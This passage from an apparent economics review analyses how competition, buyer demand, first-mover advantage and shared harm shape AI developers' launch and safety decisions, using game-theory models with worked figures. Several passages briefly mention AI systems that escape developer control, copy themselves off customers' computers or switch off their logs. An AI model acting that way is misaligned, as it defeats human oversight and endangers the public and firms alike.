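A developer may therefore delay long enough to fix the faults that lose it contracts, but not long enough to deal with the dangers that could kill people.

### What buyers have rewarded

The evidence that buyers reward safety is thin, and much of it concerns something close to safety instead of safety itself.

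Business customers have the strongest reasons to care about safety. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that independent audits would help developers win contracts from cautious companies and governments, and that insurers could offer better terms to businesses using audited models. These predictions are not based on sales figures. Trout reports that several insurers already cover AI, but only for small and medium-sized product accidents. Those policies give a developer little reason to reduce the risk of a catastrophe.

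*Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026) describes a simulation in which AI agents played companies choosing between AI vendors. The vendor that made the fewest errors in routine tasks but had a higher risk of severe losses ended with a smaller market share. This is consistent with buyers avoiding hidden risk, but the vendors also differed in price and in how well they suited each industry, and no real company was spending its own money.

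*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people could, over ten rounds, make a decision themselves or delegate it to one of ten AI systems, some of which were poor. When participants could see each system's accuracy, they avoided the poor ones well enough to offset a doubling in the number of poor systems. But even when they could see everything about the systems' quality, they delegated too little. They gave only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and earned about 20% less than if they had always delegated. The experiment measured accuracy and the quality of training data rather than safety, so it shows at most how people might respond to a safety label.

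Consumers have punished a developer for its conduct. In February 2026 OpenAI replaced Anthropic on a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*. According to Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295% in a single day. Downloads of Anthropic's Claude rose by 37% and then 51% on successive days, and on 2 March they overtook ChatGPT's in the United States for the first time, though ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times as large as Claude's. Users were reacting to a company's stance on military work, and neither model's safety had changed that weekend.

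Support for safety as a policy is easier to find. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 14,239 people to choose between proposals for regulating AI. Making safety an objective of a proposal raised the chance that people chose it by 12.5 percentage points on average, though the effect ranged from about 1 to 22 points across countries. But people who support safer AI as a policy may still buy a more permissive chatbot. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) comes closer to an actual purchase, since respondents chose between AI plans at different monthly prices. The plans also differed in how they handled personal data and whether they carried sponsored content, but not in safety.

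Some users have asked for less safety. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts that in April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter people so much that many complained, and the company withdrew the update within about a week. Later that year OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers who missed it. In October Altman said the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of concern for mental health, and promised a version with more of the personality people had liked. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), which examines the campaign to keep GPT-4o, found that some users also wanted OpenAI to reverse safety mechanisms and limits on the model's behaviour. A delay spent on strengthening restrictions would make the product worse for these customers.

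### Safety that buyers cannot observe

Suppose a safe system is worth 100 to a customer and an unsafe one 60, and safety costs the developer 30. Customers can't tell the systems apart and believe half of them are safe, so they will pay 80 for either. A developer that spends the 30 still receives 80, so it has no commercial reason to spend it. If a trustworthy audit costing 5 could reveal the difference, a safe system would sell for 100 and an unsafe one for 60. The developer would then pay 35 for safety and the audit, and receive 40 more than it would for an unsafe system.

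In theory, firms might disclose how safe their systems are without being required to. If safety is easy to prove, the safest firm publishes its results, the next safest follows so that customers won't take it for one of the worst, and soon customers assume that any firm that publishes nothing is unsafe. Erlei and colleagues note that disclosure is often only partial in practice, because sellers publish flattering results and withhold the others. AI developers can do the same, since they can choose which tests to report. Customers may also judge the industry as a whole, and Trout points out that a careless firm can then benefit from the reputation its more careful competitors have earned.

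Even a perfect audit would not make customers pay for everyone's safety. A travel agency will pay for a chatbot that doesn't embarrass it, but it gains almost nothing if the same model becomes less useful to someone planning a biological attack. The agency would share that benefit with billions of people, most of whom pay the developer nothing. For dangers of this kind, being safer than its rival gives a firm a reason to delay only if customers value protecting the public for its own sake.

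### Sharing a safety discovery

Relative and absolute safety can also conflict. Suppose firm A discovers a technique that cuts its system's chance of causing a disaster from 10% to 2%, while firm B's system remains at 10%. If A shares the technique, both systems become equally safe and A loses its advantage with customers. Suppose also that the two risks are independent, and that a disaster at either firm eliminates both firms' profits and costs everyone else 1,000.

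| A's choice | Profit without disaster, A / B | Chance of disaster | Expected profit, A / B | Expected loss to everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the technique secret | 60 / 20 | 11.8% | 52.9 / 17.6 | 118 |
| Share it | 50 / 30 | 4.0% | 48.0 / 28.8 | 40 |

A is better off by 4.9 if it keeps the technique secret, although sharing it would benefit B by 11.2 and everyone else by 78. If secrecy added only 4 to A's profit instead of 10, A would share the technique for free, because the lower risk from B's system would be worth more to A than the extra profit. In the original example, both firms would gain if B bought the technique for any sum between 4.9 and 11.2. But B can't judge what the technique is worth until A has explained it, and after that B no longer needs to pay.

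The loss of the lead may be larger than this, because safety techniques often make a system more useful too. Trout's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to guide its training and remains central to the most advanced systems. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes that laboratories coordinate their safety research so that each gains from the others' discoveries. But secrecy sometimes has a better justification than profit. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) notes that some research on protecting models from attack is safer unpublished, since attackers could learn from it, whereas research on how models work internally is mostly harmless to publish.

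A safety warning raises a similar problem even if it contains no useful technique. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a laboratory that has found proof of a dangerous capability. If it publishes the proof, defenders can protect themselves. But advanced laboratories are more likely to make such findings, so a rival may infer that it is falling behind and speed up its own research. The most advanced laboratories have the most to lose from this, and they stay silent more often.

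Suppose that a laboratory gains 3 from reporting such a finding and loses a random amount between 0 and 10 by doing so. If the rival then speeds up, an advanced laboratory loses another 4 and a less advanced one another 2. Suppose also that 60% of the laboratories that make such a finding are advanced, and that speeding up is worthwhile for the rival only if there is at least a 50% chance that the warning came from one of them. Under Ding's formulas, advanced laboratories report 15% of their findings, the others report 22.5%, and the rival speeds up after 37.5% of warnings. If a government adds a reward of 1 for each report, the reporting rates rise to 20% and 30%, but the rival speeds up after half of all warnings.

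Ding shows that without such a reward, voluntary warnings reduce the overall risk of an accident, even though they sometimes spur the rival on. The laboratory benefits from a warning only because it lowers the risk of an accident that would hurt the laboratory too, so it stays silent whenever the rival's reaction would outweigh that protection. A reward can tempt it to issue a warning even then. A confidential channel for reports can help by making each public warning less likely to provoke the rival.

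Ding opens with Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The company restricted access to the model and helped defenders repair the affected systems. Altman called the presentation "fear-based marketing". OpenAI soon expanded its own restricted-access programme for cybersecurity work, but public records don't show whether the warning changed its release schedule.

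## Being first, or letting the rival go first

When a rival is close behind, a firm may launch a system it would rather keep working on, so that the rival does not launch first. Economists call this preemption. The firm is after the first-mover advantage, the extra profit or market share that goes to whoever launches first. If that advantage is small, the firm can let its rival go first, and may even gain by watching the rival's launch.

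### A rival that might launch during the year

In the example of the firm with no rival, launching now was worth 20 and launching after a year of alignment research was worth 61.8. If a rival may launch during that year, and whoever launches first takes the whole market, waiting is worth 61.8 × (1 − p), where p is the chance that the rival launches first. With p at 50%, waiting is worth 30.9, which still beats launching now. Waiting is the better choice unless p exceeds 1 − 20/61.8, or about 68%. A rival with a 9% chance of launching in any given month has about a 68% chance of launching within the year.

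The calculation assumes that the firm is certain to be first if it launches today, that nobody takes its customers afterwards, and that its plans do not affect the rival's. It leaves out the cost of the research. It also assumes that an unsafe launch hurts only the firm responsible, although a disaster could damage every developer.

The assumption that matters most is that the second firm gets nothing. Suppose that it could still win half the market, while risking the full loss of 300. After a year of research it would expect 0.92 × 50 − 0.08 × 300 = 22, which is worth 20 today, exactly what it would get by launching now. So a firm that expects to win more than half the market from second place should wait even if its rival is certain to launch first. If the loss shrinks along with the firm's market share, about a third of the market is enough. (Both sums flatter an early launch, since a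 rival that came second would presumably win customers back in the same way.)

The rival also has a choice to make. Let the two firms be identical, each able to launch now or in a year, and let them split the market and any losses if they choose the same date. Each firm's expected profit is then:

| | Rival launches now | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| Firm launches now | 10 | 20 |
| Firm waits | 0 | 30.9 |

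If each firm expects the other to wait, both wait and earn 30.9, and if each expects the other to launch, both launch and earn 10. Neither firm would gain in either case by changing its plan alone. A firm in this position should wait only if it thinks its rival is less than 52% likely to launch immediately.

In Qi's *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (2026), firms can launch at any time. Systems improve quickly at first and then more slowly, and whoever launches first gets a fixed share of the market. Qi defines the preemption time as the earliest moment at which launching first is worth as much as letting the rival go first and then launching at the best later date. Suppose quality after t years is 1 − e^(−t), where 1 is the best possible, and the discount rate is 10%. A lone firm would launch after 2.4 years, with quality at 91% of the maximum. If the first of two firms gets 60% of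 the market, the preemption time is less than nine months, when quality is 51%. If the first firm gets 75%, it is about three and a half months, when quality is 25%.

Qi concludes that both firms release at the preemption time, but the model's payoffs contradict this. In the 60% case, a firm that launched at the same time as its rival would get half the market with a half-finished product, for a payoff of 0.24. If it waited until its system was ready, it would get the remaining 40% of the market, for a payoff of 0.29. So one firm launches very early, and the other does better by waiting.

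### What the first firm keeps

How much the first firm keeps is an empirical question. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) list several sources of first-mover advantage in AI. One is user data. Customers' prompts and corrections help a developer improve its model, especially on unusual requests it could not have foreseen, and the better model attracts more customers. Another is switching costs, since a customer who changes supplier loses an assistant that has learned their habits, and a company may have to rebuild the software around it. A third is AI-assisted research, in which a developer's best model speeds up work on the next one. Choi and colleagues acknowledge research by Hagiu and Wright suggesting that the data advantage is weaker where rivals can get similar data or where more data soon stops helping.

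Unlike the other advantages of being first, AI-assisted research doesn't require a launch. A firm gets it by using its system internally, so the advantage goes to whoever builds a system first. Launching adds to it only indirectly, by bringing in money for more chips.

The effect could still be very large. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes a scenario that begins with an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. By the end, the same computing power produces progress ten times as fast. At full speed the transition takes 18 months, but the halfway point in capability comes only after about 15, so a laboratory three months behind would be halfway there when the leader finished. These figures are assumptions. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has measured contributions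 to the code of OpenAI's programming tool Codex. It found that the share of working days on which contributors completed very demanding tasks rose from about 2% in the second quarter of 2025 to about 8% a year later. AI may well be speeding up this work, but rivals have similar tools, so the speed-up need not widen anyone's lead.

Technical leads have so far become shorter. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index of capability, and OpenAI's GPT-4 topped it for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that after Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, the top position changed 17 times, and the median model held it for about seven weeks. Some of those changes were one model replacing another from the same firm. Globaia, a website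 that charts the same data, counts 12 changes from one laboratory to another since GPT-4. Epoch AI's list of record holders shows that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro held the record for 16 days in spring 2025 before OpenAI's o3 beat it. By September 2026 Google ranked only seventh among laboratories on a similar index from Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, behind the two leaders as well as Meta, SpaceXAI and the Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.AI.

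Firms further back are also close. Epoch AI finds that the best models with downloadable weights have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. If these gaps persist, a leader that waited a year would almost certainly lose its place, and the chance of a rival launching first would be far above 68%. Whether the leader should launch at once depends on how much it could still earn by coming second.

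Evidence from customers on whether being first matters is mixed. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, studied three model releases in early 2025 using data from OpenRouter, a marketplace through which software developers can use hundreds of models. Demand for each new model rose quickly and settled within weeks, and popular apps used several models at once. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained users rapidly although Google had not been known for the strongest models, which suggests that a latecomer with a good product could find customers fast. But Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was still used more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though Claude cost $3 per million tokens (the fragments of text that models process) to Gemini's $1.25 and scored 60% on a coding test to Gemini's 73%. Fradkin cannot tell whether Claude's users valued qualities the test missed, trusted the brand, or had tools that worked best with Claude.

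*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) also finds that developers keep using older models after stronger versions appear. It suggests they do so because they have already tested the old version and adjusted their software to it, though a single snapshot of usage cannot prove this.

These developers can switch more easily than most people. Consumers seem more loyal. In the figures Lee reported, ChatGPT's mobile audience was still far larger than Claude's two years after GPT-4 lost its technical lead. ChatGPT's early launch must explain some of that gap, but its later improvements and OpenAI's marketing may also have contributed. Overall, the evidence supports the view that the first firm to launch keeps an advantage in market share after it loses its technical lead, but not that the second firm gets nothing.

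Gan works backward from the scenario's assumed racing speed to how much laboratories would have to value being first. With three laboratories each putting half their computing power into research, a month's delay would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%, yet each laboratory refuses it. Impatience and counting only its own share of the risk would explain a laboratory refusing a cut of only about 0.2 percentage points. Gan attributes the rest to the contest for first place. But Gan chooses the strength of that contest to fit the assumed speed, so the result doesn't show that being first is worth that much.

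### Two firms that can test, launch and withdraw

Choi and colleagues model two identical firms over two periods, where a launch also provides information. A safe system earns a profit in every period it is on the market. An unsafe one causes a loss in the period it launches, then the firm withdraws it and the harm ends. A firm that waits can spend the first period testing. The test never finds a safe system unsafe, but it may miss an unsafe one. Because developers use similar methods, the two systems are more likely to be both safe or both unsafe than if their risks were unrelated.

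If both firms launch in the same period, each takes half the market and half of the usual profit or loss. If one launches a safe system first and the other follows, the first keeps more than half.

In this model, a firm that waits learns more about its system but doesn't make it safer, and loses a whole period's profit. So both firms launch immediately whenever doing so would make money on average, knowing that they can withdraw. The firm in the running example would also launch, since launching now was worth 20 to it. A firm with no rival may launch to learn about its system even when it would lose money in the first period. If the two periods count equally, such a firm never delays for a test that catches fewer than half of all unsafe systems, because launching and watching is a better test.

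Choi and colleagues therefore concentrate on launches that lose money at first. Suppose a safe system earns 100 a period and an unsafe one loses 100. There is a 45% chance that both systems are safe and a 55% chance that both are unsafe, and the test is perfect. Launching in the first period loses 10 on average and reveals nothing that the test would not. If both firms wait, each earns 22.5 on average. The table shows each firm's expected profit for different first-mover advantages.

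| Share the first firm keeps | If the rival waits: launch / wait | If the rival launches: launch / wait | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 23.8 / 22.5 | 17.5 / 11.3 | Both launch |
| 65% | 19.3 / 22.5 | 17.5 / 15.8 | Both launch or both wait |
| 55% | 14.8 / 22.5 | 17.5 / 20.3 | Both wait |

When the first firm to launch keeps 75%, each firm earns more by launching early, whether or not the other waits. Both therefore launch early and earn 17.5 each, although they would have earned 22.5 each, and the highest combined profit, if both had waited. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom.

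At 65%, whether each firm launches depends on what it expects the other to do. Neither wants to launch alone, but each would rather join a rival's launch than stay out. Choi and colleagues describe this as a race driven by fear of missing out. It arises because a firm that launches alone bears the whole expected loss of 10, whereas two firms that launch together lose 5 each. A rival's launch therefore halves a firm's expected loss from launching, as well as making its own launch more urgent.

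Similar technology makes such races more likely. If the two systems' risks were independent, the chance that both were safe would be 20% instead of 45%. A safe firm would then face a safe competitor less often, so a head start would be worth less. Both firms could wait even if the first to launch got a 75% share.

Halving each firm's losses when both launch is reasonable for accidents that happen to customers, since a firm with half as many customers has about half as many accidents. It fits badly if the danger is a system that escapes its developer's control, because a second unsafe launch then adds to the danger. If each firm lost the full 100 from its own unsafe launch, launching alongside the rival in the table would be worth −10. In the row where the first firm gets a 75% share, one firm would launch and the other would wait. Both would wait in the other two rows, so the fear-of-missing-out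 race would disappear, at least in this example.

### Waiting for the other firm to find out

When tests are unreliable, a firm can learn something from a rival's launch that it could not learn in its own laboratory. If the two systems are similar and the rival's fails, the firm can cancel its own launch without having lost anything.

In another version of the example, the test misses a quarter of unsafe systems, the chance that both systems are unsafe is 60%, and the first firm keeps 60% of the market. If both launch at once, each expects 10. If one launches alone, it expects 4, while the firm that waits and watches expects 16. If neither launches, each relies on its imperfect test and expects 6.9. Neither will go first, because 4 is less than 6.9, so together they expect 13.8 instead of a possible 20. Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry.

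At a slightly lower risk of 56%, one firm does launch and the other waits. The leader expects 14.4 and the follower 17.6, so each would prefer to be second.

This kind of waiting makes sense only if the rival's experience is more informative than the firm's own test. If the test is accurate enough, the firm would launch a system that passed even after seeing the rival's fail, so it gains nothing by letting the rival go first. Even if the two systems' risks are unrelated and a firm learns nothing from its rival's launch, it may still wait in the hope that the rival's system fails and leaves it the whole market.

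As the probability of an unsafe system rises, the market passes through three regimes. With equal weight on both periods, a loss as large as the profit, and a 75% share for the first firm, they are as follows:

| Chance that a system is unsafe | What can go wrong for the two firms |
|---|---|
| 50% to 60% | Both launch too early |
| 60% to 73% | Too few launch early |
| Above 73% | Nothing: neither launches early, and neither should |

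When the risk is below 50%, an immediate launch makes money on average, so both firms launch, which maximizes their combined profit. Just above 50%, the expected loss from launching early is small, and the prize for being first outweighs it. As the risk grows, the loss increases and a head start is less likely to be worth anything, so letting the rival experiment becomes more attractive. Eventually the risk is too high for an early launch even if the firms act together. A larger first-mover advantage extends the range of risk in which races occur. If the first firm keeps 90% of the market, this range reaches 64%, and it never goes beyond 67%.

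These percentages hold only if an unsafe launch costs as much as a safe one earns. If it cost three times as much, as in the running example, the firms would face these problems once the risk reached 25%. The regimes mark where a distortion can happen, but whether it does depends on how good the tests are and how similar the systems are. Choi and colleagues also assume that when two outcomes are possible, the firms settle on the one that is better for both. Without that assumption, fear of missing out can also cause races in the middle regime.

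Better testing makes waiting more profitable for the two firms together, but each still has a reason to get ahead of the other, so it doesn't steadily reduce either problem.

"Too few" means fewer than would maximize the firms' combined profit. If a disaster would do great harm to everyone else and the two periods count equally, society does best in this model when neither firm launches in the first period, so each firm's reluctance to go first protects the public.

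### Learning from a limited release

If a launch reveals things that tests cannot, that is also an argument for releasing early on purpose. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) examines this argument from the point of view of a planner who cares about society as a whole. (The paper is a draft of an article that *Economic Policy* published in 2025.) In the model, AI may turn out to be harmful, and the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of the economy that uses it. If a fifth of the economy adopts a harmful AI, there is a 20% chance of discovering the harm in that period.

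Suppose full adoption would bring benefits of 10 a period and, if the AI is harmful, damage of 40. If people could learn nothing more about the risk, adoption would be worthwhile only when the chance of harm was below 25%. For the case where people learn by using the technology, the next table shows the best level of adoption in the first of two equally important periods.

| Chance that AI is harmful | If adoption is reversible | If it is irreversible |
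|---|---|---|
| 10% | Full | Full |
| 20% | Full | Two thirds |
| 28% | Full | 43% |
| 35% | Full | None |
| 45% | None | None |

When society can withdraw the AI, it should accept an expected loss in the first period for the sake of the information, up to a 40% chance of harm. When it can't, a planner who would otherwise have adopted AI everywhere becomes more cautious, while one who would have rejected it may try it on a small scale. (These figures come from Gans's payoffs. The draft's own formula for the reversible case has a minus sign where it needs a plus, which would raise the 40% limit to 67%.)

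Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, reach a more cautious conclusion because people in their model learn as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. In their main example, there is a 20% chance that the technology will prove disastrous, and if so the disaster comes after 20 years on average. The estimated chance falls with each year that passes without a disaster, to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. Half of the sectors using the technology when disaster strikes cannot switch back, and the damage ranges from one to five times their output. The best course is to begin with the least dangerous sectors and speed up later. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%, because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong.

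Gans calls this "lab learning" and shows that the case for early adoption disappears if researchers can discover the harm without a launch. Acemoglu and Lensman defend their assumption by saying that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. They also accept that early use might teach society something, but leave that possibility to future work.

Which assumption is better depends on the danger. A laboratory can check whether a model switches off its logs or helps with a biological attack. Gans points out that testing before sale works well for medicines and buildings, where the test resembles real use, but less well when the effects depend on how people respond. A short trial of AI in schools might reveal cheating but miss the new ways of learning that teachers would develop over several years. A new social media algorithm could look harmless in a trial but change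 how people behave once everyone uses it.

Gans's planner bears the burden of experimenting and gets the full benefit of what it learns. A firm that launches first also bears that burden, but its rivals can freely use what it learns. Choi and colleagues find that competing firms may therefore experiment too little. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose that regulators decide whether a system can be released immediately or must first go through a restricted trial, and then use the results to approve or withdraw it.

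A limited release can give defenders a head start as well as produce information. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) argues that developers should give models with hacking abilities to defenders first. Attackers only have to exploit a flaw once they find it, while defenders have to write, test and install a repair, so releasing a model to both at the same time helps attackers more. Early access for defenders can offset that advantage. In the paper's simulations, it is the developer's best choice in 80% to 95% of cases, though the inputs are estimates from language models.

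Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview gave defenders such a head start. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 large organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June 2026, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos. The timing suggests that AI helped find many of them, but the count does not measure how many attacks the repairs prevented.

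The case for learning by release is weakest for the disasters people fear most from AGI. Even if society could withdraw a harmful system after one period, it would still suffer that period's damage. If the damage were 1,000 times the benefit, in Gans's model a launch would be justified only when the chance of harm was below 0.2%, compared with 0.1% if there were nothing to learn. Over two equal periods, learning can at most double the acceptable risk.

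Gans also assumes that a release one tenth the size does one tenth of the damage. That is plausible for bad legal advice or cheating in schools. But a system that could copy itself out of a customer's computers might do as much harm if released to ten companies as to ten million people, and withdrawing the product would not remove the copies.

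## When an unsafe launch harms every firm

A system that copied itself out of a customer's computers could damage every AI developer's business, including those that had launched nothing. If a government banned advanced AI after such an accident, it would probably not exempt the careful firms. Shared harm is damage that an unsafe system does to every firm, whichever one launched it. The earlier calculation of when a rival makes delay unprofitable did not include shared harm.

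In that calculation, launching now at 80% safety was worth 20, launching after a year at 92% was worth 61.8, and delay paid as long as the chance of being beaten was below about 68%. Suppose now that the rival would launch at 80% safety, and that its failure would cost the waiting firm 300 as well. Being beaten then brings an expected loss of 0.20 × 300 = 60, or 54.5 after a year's discounting. If p is the chance of being beaten, waiting is worth

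61.8 × (1 − p) − 54.5 × p

This equals 20 when p is about 36%. A rival with a 3.6% chance of launching in any given month reaches that level within a year. Without shared harm, the required chance was 9% a month.

The effect depends on what kind of failure the firm expects.

| What the rival's failure does to the firm that waited | Chance of being beaten above which the firm should launch now |
|---|---|
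| Leaves it the whole market | 85% |
| Nothing | 68% |
| Costs it 150 | 47% |
| Costs it 300 | 36% |

If the rival's chatbot only embarrassed its customers, they might switch to the firm that had waited, and that possibility is a reason to wait. The firm has a reason to hurry only if the rival's failure would damage the whole industry.

Even then, the 36% figure holds only if launching first would stop the rival from launching. If the rival is equally likely to release its system whether the firm launches or waits, the firm faces the same expected loss in both cases, so the loss no longer affects the choice and the limit returns to 68%. The releases of the past three years fit the second case better, since no new model has kept competitors off the market for long. The 36% figure would apply to a first AGI powerful enough for its owner to end the race.

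Launching now would also be bad for the two firms together, because the firm that launches expects to gain 20 while its rival expects to lose 60.

### Tan's two thresholds

Tan draws a stronger conclusion from shared harm, which is that the size of the catastrophe has no effect at all on the decision to launch. The players in the model are two "sovereign agents", with the United States and China in mind, but the payoffs can describe firms equally well. V is the value of the prize, π (pi) the probability that the system is safe, D the damage that a catastrophe does to each player, I the cost of launching, and S the share of the prize that goes to whoever comes second. Then:

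leader's payoff = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower's payoff = SπV − (1 − π)D

The follower saves the cost of launching but suffers the same damage with the same probability. A firm wants to lead when the leader's payoff is higher than the follower's. The term (1 − π)D appears in both, so it cancels, and what remains is a launch threshold:

V = I / ((1 − 2S)π)

If the launch cost is 10, safety is 80% and the follower gets nothing, the threshold is 10 / 0.8 = 12.5. Each firm will try to launch first for any prize above 12.5, whether it would lose 300 or 3,000 in a catastrophe.

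The damage does affect whether launching makes money. The leader breaks even when its own payoff is zero, which requires a prize of

V = (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π)

If the damage is 300, this is (10 + 60) / 0.8 = 87.5. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". If the prize is 50, for example, the leader expects 40 − 60 − 10 = −30 and the follower expects −60. Each firm would rather lose 30 than 60, so each tries to launch first, although both would be better off if neither launched.

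Tan also calculates when launching would raise the two players' combined payoff. Both suffer the damage, so it counts twice, and the prize has to reach (10 + 120) / 0.8 = 162.5. Tan calls this the social planner's threshold, but it leaves out everyone except the two players.

Safety research narrows the gap between the thresholds:

| Probability of safety | Launch threshold | Leader breaks even | Both firms together break even |
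|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20.0 | 320.0 | 620.0 |
| 80% | 12.5 | 87.5 | 162.5 |
| 92% | 10.9 | 37.0 | 63.0 |
| 99% | 10.1 | 13.1 | 16.2 |

Almost all of the narrowing comes from the break-even thresholds. The launch threshold also falls slightly, because a safer system is more likely to win the prize.

Two statements in the May 2026 draft need correcting. According to its Proposition 3, the launch threshold minus the break-even threshold grows with the damage. The subtraction should be the other way round. If the damage rises from 300 to 400, the launch threshold stays at 12.5 while the break-even threshold rises from 87.5 to 112.5, so the gap grows from 75 to 100. The draft's condition for the gap to exist is also wrong, since it depends on V, which appears in neither threshold. Requiring the launch threshold to be the lower of the two gives

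(1 − π)D > S × I / (1 − 2S)

If the follower gets nothing, the right-hand side is zero, and any risk of harm creates a gap. If the follower gets 40% of the prize, the expected harm must exceed 20 to create one, and in the example it is 60. Neither correction changes Tan's verbal conclusion that a worse catastrophe widens the range of loss-making launches.

The launch threshold depends heavily on the follower's share. If that share is 40%, the prize has to reach 62.5 before either firm wants to lead. Tan sets the share close to zero, arguing that the first AGI would give its owner dominance in every field. Market-share evidence for today's products suggests that followers get much more. Tan's two remedies, liability and prize-sharing, both act on terms that do not cancel.

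### A premium for the firm that thinks itself safer

The damage stops cancelling if a firm believes that its own system is safer than its rival's. Suppose it puts its own probability of safety at 80% and the rival's at 75%, and that the follower again gets nothing. The gain from leading is then

80% × V − I + D × (80% − 75%)

Tan calls the last term the saviour premium. Here it is 300 × 0.05 = 15, which is more than the launch cost of 10. The firm would therefore want to lead even if the prize were worthless (V = 0), because it would expect −60 − 10 = −70 if it led and −75 if it followed.

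The premium grows with the damage, and would be 50 at a damage of 1,000. A firm that trusts itself more than its rival is therefore more eager to launch the more it fears a catastrophe. Tan infers that a "warning shot", a limited disaster that convinces everyone the danger is real, could speed up the race. There is little evidence to test this. OpenAI briefly paused part of its training after the Hugging Face hack instead of accelerating, but the hack was a minor incident.

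The premium measures only how much better it is to lead than to let this particular rival lead. It doesn't make the launch any safer, so a firm with a system that is 80% safe still needs a prize of 87.5 to break even.

### "We must lead because others are less careful"

Tan finds this reasoning among the heads of AI companies. Amodei has argued that Anthropic needs to be at the frontier to "maximize leverage" over the industry's safety standards. Elon Musk presented his company xAI as a corrective to misaligned competitors, and Altman has described American-led AGI as the only hedge against authoritarian versions. These arguments differ. Altman's compares political systems more than safety methods, and Amodei's supports being near the front, which does not require launching before everyone else. To justify an early launch, a firm needs a longer argument:

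1. If we wait, a rival will probably launch first.
2. The rival's system would be more dangerous than ours.
3. Our launch would prevent the rival's, or make it less harmful.
4. Hurrying will not use up our advantage in safety.
5. Hurrying will not make the rival hurry too.

Launching before a rival can be more profitable than waiting even when it makes a disaster more likely. With the rival's system at 75% safety and a shared loss of 300, the firm in the running example earns more by launching now if the rival's chance of launching within the year is above about 32%. Launching now carries a 20% chance of disaster, while waiting carries an 8% chance if the rival holds off and a 25% chance if it doesn't. Launching now therefore reduces the risk only if the rival's chance of launching is above about 71%. Between 32% and 71%, the firm profits from launching early but increases the risk of disaster,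 even though it believes it is helping by keeping a less safe system off the market.

A firm can easily believe that its rivals are more dangerous, and the belief is hard to check, because the firm knows its own precautions in detail but sees a competitor's only from outside. Two firms can each rate their own system 80% safe and the other's 75% safe, although they can't both be right. Each firm then adds a premium of 15 to the value of leading. If both systems are in fact 75% safe, neither firm gains any safety from being first, but the race has still become more intense.

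Overconfidence matters more as the number of firms grows. Tan connects the premium to the "unilateralist's curse", an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and colleagues. When any one of several actors can take a step alone, the most optimistic one decides for all of them. If each of five firms had an independent 20% chance of wrongly judging its system safe enough, there would be a 67% chance that at least one would launch by mistake.

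Reversing the comparison is one way to test a firm's sincerity. If a firm found that its own system was 75% safe and its rival's was 80% safe, the premium would become a penalty of 15. The firm should then want to lead only if the prize were above 33.3, compared with 13.3 if the two systems were equally safe. A firm that uses the argument in good faith should be able to say which competitor it would give way to, and on what evidence.

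The weakest claim is probably that an early launch would prevent the rival's. If both systems end up in use and their risks are independent, the chance that both are safe is 0.80 × 0.75, or 60%, so the careful firm's launch would raise the chance of disaster from 25% to 40%. To reduce the danger, the launch would have to take away the rival's customers or funding, or give defenders tools that make the rival's system less harmful.

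By hurrying, the firm also gives up some of the safety its claim depends on. In the example, it gives up the chance to reach 92% in order to launch at 80%, ahead of a rival at 75%. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing always involves a willingness to sacrifice some safety for speed, and that it makes opponents more likely to race as well. If so, the rival's chance of launching within the year depends partly on what the firm does. If that chance is 60% when the firm waits quietly and 80% when it visibly accelerates, the firm can't use the 80% figure to justify accelerating.

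The argument succeeds only if the firm has outside evidence that it is safer, a rival is about to launch, and the firm's own launch would displace that rival. All three conditions might hold if the rival is reckless and weeks from release, but the firm would struggle to show even that it is safer than another large developer with similar methods and staff.

### Dividing resources between speed and safety

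Tan treats the safety of each system as given at the moment of launch. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models safety as something firms choose. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which reduces the risk of "doom" but slows the firm down. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and the resulting AGI is more likely to be catastrophic.

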